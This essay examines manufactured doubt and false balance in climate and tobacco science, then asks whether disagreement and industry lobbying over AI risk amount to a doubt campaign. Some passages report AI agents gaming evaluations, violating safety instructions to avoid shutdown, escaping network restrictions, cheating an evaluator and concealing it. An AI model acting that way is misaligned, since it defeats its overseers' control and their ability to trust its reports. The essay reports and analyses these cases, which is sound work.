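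*Seepage*, Shaping Tomorrow's World's summary of the argument, lists three psychological reasons why doubt campaigns can influence scientists. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down a risk to avoid fitting the stereotype. If critics get a lot of publicity, scientists may wrongly think that few colleagues share their view, and so keep quiet. People also tend to underestimate how much persuasion affects them, so scientists may absorb an argument even while rebutting it.

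The main example is the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998, when temperatures rose more slowly for about a decade. Critics said that warming had stopped. Climate scientists responded with more than 200 papers, many of which used the word "pause" or "hiatus". Unusually fast warming in the 15 years up to 2007 had not prompted a similar effort. But the papers on the pause still concluded that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, so at worst the scientists had adopted a misleading description.

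Richard Betts of the British Met Office objected that scientists had other reasons to study the slowdown. For example, governments planning for climate change had begun to ask for forecasts ten years ahead. He also doubted that any climate scientist saw the slowdown as a challenge to the basic theory. In *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, Lewandowsky replied by quoting papers that presented it as one. He agreed that governments wanted such forecasts but thought this irrelevant. The demand for forecasts seems relevant, because it would have given scientists an ordinary reason to study a slowdown that lasted about ten years.

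There is some direct evidence that attacks make scientists more guarded. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler said he suspected that attacks had led him to water down his public statements. One set of interviews covered scientists who had received freedom of information requests. All of them had changed how they communicated, and many censored themselves. The interviews show an effect on the scientists' correspondence, but they don't show that published findings changed. Another study found that new results tended to show the IPCC had been too cautious, but scientists' ordinary reluctance to overstate could also explain this.

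Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, admit that the evidence in the 2015 paper was circumstantial. They built a simulation in which 1,000 scientists and contrarians begin almost certain that the climate is not changing. Each year they examine the real temperature record and tell one another what trend they see. The scientists look at the last 15 years, while the contrarians look at the last three and subtract a fixed amount from any warming. Without that subtraction, simulated contrarians who looked only at short periods eventually accepted the warming.

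Contrarians had almost no effect on the simulated scientists when they made up 3 percent of both the group and the voices in the discussion. Larger shares delayed the scientists' agreement but never prevented it. During the years of the supposed pause, contrarians had a clear effect only if they accounted for at least 20 percent of the voices. The simulation also doesn't test the psychological explanation, because its scientists never fear being called alarmists. They are slower to agree because they receive erratic three-year trends from the contrarians.

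### False balance

False balance in the press can have much the same effect as a propagandist. In another version of their simulation, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who shares one result favoring each side every round. Compared with reporting two results at random, this never improved policymakers' beliefs and often slowed their progress toward the truth. With the studies of 10 people described above, a favorable study scores about +3.5 on average and an unfavorable one about −3. A balanced pair therefore adds only about half a point on average, while two studies chosen at random add about two points.

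Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether presenting both sides misleads people even when they know how many experts are on each side. He gave online participants a table for each of ten films showing how many critics gave it good, mixed or bad reviews. Some participants also saw excerpts from the best and worst reviews, labeled as such. All participants then estimated each film's overall score.

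Participants who saw the two excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. In three versions of the experiment, with roughly 180 to 280 people each, the differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. Their estimates were significantly further from the true scores only in the first version.

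Koehler then gave 393 people the views of a panel of economists on one of four questions. On a carbon tax, for instance, 93 percent of the panel agreed that it would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. When the economists largely agreed, the comments made participants see less agreement and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided. The effects were small, accounting for about 3 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in perceived agreement and 2 percent in the policy answers.

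Three later experiments were about climate change, where many people already have firm opinions. Contrarian views lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree, whoever expressed them. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that a statement emphasizing the broad consensus reduced the weight participants gave to those views. This is compatible with Koehler's results, since a clear statement can offset much of the damage even if people who see the numbers would judge better without the opposing comments.

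News coverage has given contrarians far more than their share of attention. They make up at most 3 percent of publishing climate scientists, but more than half of the coverage in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 balanced their views against those of other scientists. Lewandowsky and colleagues added a simulated public to their model and found that it remained unsure about warming only if contrarians were overrepresented in the messages it received. To match American opinion, they had to give contrarians up to half of the messages. But the simulated public took far longer to accept climate change than Americans did, perhaps because the model leaves out politics and trust.

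Even if false balance changes what people think experts believe, it may not change which policies people support. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites an experiment in which telling people about the scientific consensus had no effect on their support for climate policies. By then, people had been forming opinions on climate change for decades. False balance may do more harm on a newer question, where people have little information besides what experts say.

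## Is disagreement about AI risk honest dissent or manufactured doubt?

Most people depend on experts for what they know about the risks of advanced AI, and the experts disagree enormously. People who know how the tobacco industry manufactured doubt about the harms of smoking may suspect experts who play down the danger. But researchers also disagree honestly about hard questions, and accusing a critic of manufacturing doubt is an easy way to avoid answering the criticism.

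### Tests for harmful dissent

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They wanted to identify dissent that harms science itself, for example by making researchers answer endless objections or avoid a subject for fear of attack. In their view, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this way if it meets four conditions together:

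- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters avoid risks to producers at the expense of the public.
- These two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Producer risk is the chance that a company loses sales to a needless rule, and public risk is the chance that people fall ill because officials wrongly cleared a product. The tobacco industry's study of smoke in 16 American cities seems to meet all four of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. If it was wrong about workplaces, officials who trusted it would leave people in harmful smoke. Its misleading grouping of workplaces favored cigarette makers, while office workers bore the risk. Biddle and Leuschner don't consider what dissenters intended, so even a sincere scientist can meet their conditions.

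Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that tests of this kind are unreliable. Mainstream scientists also break their field's standards, and dissenters sometimes have good reason to challenge those standards. People disagree about which consequences are severe and who should bear them, so a test of how someone weighs risks may reveal only a difference in values. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that if journals or agencies shut out the dissenters they consider harmful, they will shut out some who are right, and others will keep quiet to avoid being labeled harmful.

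Clair Patterson could have been shut out this way, since he was a geochemist contradicting the medical specialists on lead. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would not have excluded him, because his dissent protected the public rather than the producers. But for the same reason, their test can never exclude someone who exaggerates a danger.

Attempts to sort AI skeptics have had similar problems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, distinguish denialists, who dismiss the dangers of AI, from skeptics, who accept some danger but question its extent. Yet they classify all doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the doubters are wrong. They also say their survey will implicitly reveal critics' motivations, but later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive.

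A bad motive doesn't make an argument false. Ronald Fisher took money from cigarette makers, but researchers still had to answer his theory that inherited traits explained the link between smoking and lung cancer with evidence about smokers, and they did. Motive matters more when the audience can't check the argument. A minister who reads a two-page brief has to trust that the writer chose the studies fairly.

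### What there is to attack

A doubt campaign needs a finding to attack, and the most authoritative findings about AI are in two consensus assessments. In one of these, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, including China. They reported in February that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks.

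Bengio and colleagues' findings about safety testing were more worrying. It had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out that risk is weaker evidence than showing that the models do help, and the report's wording reflects the difference.

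The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition, from January 2025, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely.

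The United Nations General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members come from every region. Its preliminary report of July 2026 represents a broad consensus, so members need not agree with every sentence. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and the panel saw growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

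The panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions on several other subjects. It did not know whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks would add up to growth across an economy, or what would happen to jobs. It found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the danger of a deliberate pandemic remained poorly understood. It also had little evidence on whether existing AI rules work.

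In September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief about an incident at OpenAI. According to the brief, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

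The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe case. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it added that it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. That position is defensible, but the panel also announced in the press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This sweeping conclusion is easier for an opponent to attack than the description of what the agents did.

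Some of the panel's sharpest critics think it was too easy on the companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the OpenAI incident mainly as a failure of the model rather than of corporate oversight, and so neglected ordinary legal liability. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint about the July report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had defined AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but the UN panel defined it as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning anyone who sets their goals.

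These critics do not meet Biddle and Leuschner's third condition, since they want companies to bear more of the risk. The panel also gave their objection some support when it said the immediate lesson of the incident was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a company can be negligent while its model also pursues goals that nobody intended. Legal liability would give OpenAI a reason to prevent another break-in, though engineers would still need to know why the agents attempted this one.

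Assessors can have interests too. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Readers are entitled to know about such ties, just as they were entitled to know who had paid for reviews of second-hand smoke. The ties don't refute the panel's account of the incident, which also drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator.

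### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers collected in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Three questions asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and different people received different versions.

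| Cause of the catastrophe | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. About two thirds still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

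The answers are also inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI in any way, yet the median was twice as high for the narrower question, perhaps because the mention of control brought a vivid scenario to mind. The forecasts of progress had a similar problem. Respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave even odds that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. The survey shows that many researchers take catastrophe seriously, but it does not measure how likely catastrophe is.

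Nonresponse is another problem, because only about 15 percent of the people invited took part. If 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if no nonrespondents shared that view, to about 91 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the bias by telling people little about the questions before they agreed to take part, but they could not rule it out. The answers are also three years old, and building AI does not make the respondents good at forecasting its effects.

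Respondents agreed more about what to do, with about 70 percent wanting society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. Researchers can want this equally whether they put the chance of extinction at 2 percent or 40 percent.

A well-known statement from 2023 relied on the same distinction. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, signed it. The statement gives no probability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites it to support its own claim that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. But it also quotes Hinton, who once called 10 percent within 20 years a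 reasonable number and another time put the risk at more than 50 percent. Because his estimates differ this much, his signature is poor evidence for any particular figure.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without a figure for the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wanted as many people as possible to think about the question. He notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation, since about eight billion people are alive. Nobody has shown that such a reduction can be made, but his reason for wanting the question studied would still hold even if the answer were quite uncertain.

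Both sides can exploit the difference between calling AI risk a priority and estimating its probability. An opponent of regulation can point to the wide range of estimates and suggest that experts don't agree there is a problem, while a campaigner can list the famous signatories and suggest that they all expect a disaster. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) contrasts the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade with his own greater fear of "humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Hubinger gave his number as a personal estimate, and human misuse is a concern in both assessments.

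### The case of Narayanan and Kapoor

Some older arguments for ignoring the risk no longer hold. In a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for general AI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". That was reasonable when nobody had a general-purpose agent to experiment on, but researchers now have such agents.

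The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have a stronger case. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they wrote that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful" because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They developed the argument that year in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from a physical theory. Nobody has comparable records or theory for AI, so estimates of its risk rest only on personal judgment.

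Skilled forecasters exist, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success at forecasting ordinary events is good evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. Under the usual scoring method, a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still have an excellent record. The method averages the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a kind of event happens once in a thousand times and a forecaster always gives it a 1 percent chance, the forecast is ten times too high, but on average it worsens the score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or less than one ten-thousandth of a point.

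This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but governments still have to judge how serious the risk is. A government that spends nothing on a risk is treating it as small, whether or not anyone has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help under many different assumptions, such as better defenses for computer networks, and avoid drastic ones that make sense only if a particular forecast is right.

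In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they explained why they expect such policies to be enough. They described AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argued that keeping control would not require drastic government action or a technical breakthrough. They expect companies to take decades to adopt AI throughout the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to apply familiar safeguards, including audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They also worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands to prevent misuse would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

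Since then they have found a good deal of common ground with people who expect much faster change. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years, and in late 2025 they published a joint article with the team that wrote it. The two groups agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI with human intentions, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency, auditing and reporting were beneficial. They still disagreed about how soon AI might become powerful enough to make ordinary safeguards inadequate.

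Narayanan and Kapoor then worked with Stephan Rabanser and others on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Skorburg uses this finding to argue that an AI takeover is unlikely for now, though he expects the gap between capability and reliability to close. The argument works for plans in which many steps must all succeed. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time has only about a 36 percent chance of completing 20 steps in a row. But when an agent needs to succeed only once, it can make up for poor reliability by trying again. If a method of breaking into a network works 5 percent of the time, 100 independent attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

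The OpenAI incident fits both views. If stricter network security would have stopped the agents, then familiar safeguards were adequate and the company failed to use them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it, and audits and monitoring work less well on a system that hides what it is doing. The incident therefore makes it less certain that no technical breakthrough is needed, although it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption.

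Whatever the merits of their case, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor don't behave like people running a doubt campaign. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues lists Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Frederick Seitz, by contrast, attacked the IPCC from outside without asking its authors for an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor have also published their reasoning in detail and support rules that would produce evidence against their views if those views are wrong.

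### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The sharpest accusation of manufactured doubt in AI concerns the standard of evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of this kind from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying regulation had to be based on empirical evidence.

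Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics similarly argued that year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet a high evidentiary standard. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. For example, an AI model that gives a would-be poisoner a recipe adds little risk if the poisoner could find the same recipe with a search engine.

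Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such demands can be self-defeating because companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others come without warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth, and its good record had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

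Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban on some use of AI, but they consider it a reason to hurry with rules that make developers register large models, report incidents, assess risks and let outsiders check the assessments. They listed 15 such measures and found that by February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, while the United States had only a government institute for studying AI risk.

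This is a persuasive answer to Casado. Governments can't learn the marginal risk of a model if only its developer can test it properly, and the UN panel later described a situation close to this. The argument is less persuasive about the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, but an outside risk assessment takes far more work than registration. They answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, but that does little to help smaller companies.

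They also compare calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns, and invite readers to guess who made three similar-sounding statements. The statements came from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, S. Fred Singer writing about the climate in 1990, and Lofgren's group. The similarity proves little, because whether such a statement misleads depends on the evidence at the time. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but thought that unequivocal detection of the human influence on climate was probably a decade or more away.

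### The undisclosed affiliations

The more serious charge, from Casper and colleagues, is that five of the 17 academics on Bommasani's article had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose these ties. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one company. Li's company, World Labs, had received money from Casado's firm.

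In October 2024 the authors disclosed in a note that several of them had affiliations beyond the universities listed, and stated that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate, and they are right. The note doesn't identify which authors or companies were involved, so a legislator would still have to look them up. But most of these jobs were public knowledge, so carelessness is more likely than deliberate concealment.

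Biddle and Leuschner's conditions give different results for the article and for Casado's essay.

| Condition | Bommasani's group | Casado |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly dismissing the risk could be disastrous | Yes | Yes |
| The dissent violates established standards | In disclosure only | Not clearly |
| It protects producers at the public's expense | Mostly no | Largely yes |
| Different people bear the two risks | Partly | Partly |

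Both pieces are policy arguments rather than research, so the condition about standards fits them poorly. Bommasani's group broke a disclosure rule, but nobody has accused them of distorting a result. Casado wrote under his firm's name, so readers could see his interest. On the third condition, Bommasani's group reserved the high standard for far-reaching policies and called for incident reporting and independent testing in the meantime, while Casado's standard would delay any new kind of rule. The last condition is only partly met because a needless restriction on AI would hurt patients waiting for new drugs as well as investors.

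Later events also count against treating Bommasani's group as part of a campaign to delay, because people who had asked for more evidence helped shape rules for gathering it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two other experts for advice on regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Bommasani was a lead writer of their report, published in June 2025. It cited the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries as warnings of what happens when companies keep risk information to themselves, and it recommended transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the report and required several of these measures. The law was weaker than the bill he had vetoed and came a year later, so supporters of SB 1047 can still argue that the demand for evidence delayed and weakened regulation.

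Bengio and colleagues list Bommasani and Casper in the writing group for the 2026 safety report, and Varoquaux among the senior advisers. Casper and his co-authors had also thanked Bommasani for discussing their paper with them. Cigarette makers and the scientists they fought did not collaborate in this way.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Whether someone is making a finding look weaker than it is depends on which finding they doubt. Anyone who denied that AI agents have broken out of their restrictions would contradict a documented event, much as the cigarette makers contradicted the studies of Doll and Hill. An estimate of the chance of extinction contradicts no measurement, whether it is below 1 percent or as high as 50 percent, because there is no body of fact on that question like the one Brown & Williamson wanted to compete with in 1969.

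The dispute over leaded gasoline in 1925 is a closer match to the one over AI risk, because most of the harm to the public was still to come and nobody could yet prove it. Robert Kehoe may have been sincere in demanding proof, but his demand was harmful because the companies selling lead paid for most of the research that could have provided it.

This suggests that asking about AI skeptics' motives is less useful than asking whether, when they call for more evidence, they support letting people outside the companies collect it. The answer can't settle who is right about the risk, and someone may oppose a reporting rule because it is badly drafted or too expensive. But a person's record on such rules is public long before anyone knows whether the warnings were correct. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani have supported outside scrutiny. Judging Casado's essay in the same way requires looking at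 which rules his firm and the companies it invests in have spent money to stop.

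## Are AI companies and their investors running a doubt campaign?

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) asked whether companies might someday exploit doubts about superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, as cigarette makers had exploited doubts about whether smoking causes cancer. He found only hints of this. Some AI researchers played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, and a few technology executives voiced doubts that also suited their companies. But the skeptics did not run advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack the scholars who worried about the danger. One exception was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who published a remark comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump but apologized for it.

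Baum thought companies would have a strong motive to politicize such doubts if superintelligence became profitable and governments threatened to regulate it. Companies could already borrow arguments from many sincere skeptics, and nobody could settle the question because the technology did not exist. He also expected the tactic to work unusually well, since many of the experts on the danger were the people who would build the technology. He compared this to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study its link to cancer.

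*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars each by September 2026. By then California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI. Uncertainty about the risk had shrunk in one respect, because AI agents had broken out of test environments, but experts still disagreed greatly about the chance of a catastrophe. The companies therefore have the motive and the opportunity that Baum described. Whether they are running a doubt campaign depends on what they and their investors have funded, said and withheld.

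### Election money

Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI money in the 2026 US elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. The first network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

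| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million by October 22 |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

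All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts donations to Leading the Future from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans, a married couple, at $125 million. White's tracker shows only $80.8 million from all donors. By either count, nearly all the money came from the firm, its founders and the Brockmans.

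Public First's money is harder to trace, because its parent organization, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this, about a quarter, and gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence elections. But with $40 million for public education, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees also gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the network's super PACs.

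Koltai's organization, Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the ads never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded ads praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican who was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also ran ads that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. Voters could easily misunderstand why someone had paid for such ads, but the ads made no false claims about the risks of AI. The networks' dispute is over how to address those risks.

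Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote an essay asking governments to wait until they understood AI's marginal risks. His firm's money helped pay for the campaign against Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. The act requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Those reports are part of the evidence Casado says governments need. A national law could require the same reports, so someone can prefer one without opposing the collection of evidence. But Congress had not passed such a law, and overriding the state laws first would leave governments with less of that evidence.

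Bores lost the Democratic primary in June despite Public First's support. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and told both camps on election night that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026). After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expense in those elections was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost. Even before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending may still have deterred legislators from sponsoring bills after they saw what happened to Bores, though nobody can count how many.

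### Paid messages

Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not disclose its donors. According to Citation Needed, it organizes "grassroots" opposition to stricter regulation and presents that opposition as having broad public support. Build American AI resembles TASSC, the front group that attacked "junk science" for Philip Morris, but its own link to the AI industry is public.

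Other sponsors are better hidden. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes marketing agencies that allegedly offered social media creators thousands of dollars per video to promote American AI. The suggested scripts had creators cook or look after children while mentioning the need to stay ahead of China. Some creators took the money and others refused.

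In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) suspected that someone was paying them but did not establish it. If both these posts and the videos warning about Chinese AI were paid for, they probably had different sponsors, since the posts opposed a bill meant to slow Chinese AI down. The videos gave viewers a reason to want faster development and the posts opposed one restriction, but neither told people that AI was safe.

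### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

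Anthropic's leaders did not dismiss Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*). By contrast, Brown & Williamson sued its former research chief, Jeffrey Wigand, when he spoke out about cigarettes in 1995.

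Other people questioned Coxon's motives. Within two days, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become much more complicated. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon said he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. If so, he probably lost money by resigning when he did, which is evidence against greed as his motive but has no bearing on whether he is right about the danger.

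For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to help search X by keyword, collect more than 10,000 posts, and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, each of which became much more common right after Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics on the left, including Jim Stewartson, dismissed the fears as industry hype.

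Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted the backlash, so his method can identify loud critics but can't measure the industry's share of all criticism. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation that 100 million people hear about will set off a burst of hostile posts whether or not anyone organizes them. The case against the tobacco companies rested on memos and payments, which are stronger evidence than shared employers and similar slogans. Johnston also has an interest in the answer, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025.

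Johnston describes four of the nine lines of attack. Critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left", attacked the evaluator METR, and argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. The last concerns the remedy, but the other three discredit the people giving the warning, which can make the danger look smaller without an argument about the danger itself. Some critics went further and called the concern a "psyop", and President Trump called it a hoax. These accusations are the nearest thing in AI to the attacks on Ben Santer, although Seitz was more specific and accused Santer of making particular changes to one chapter.

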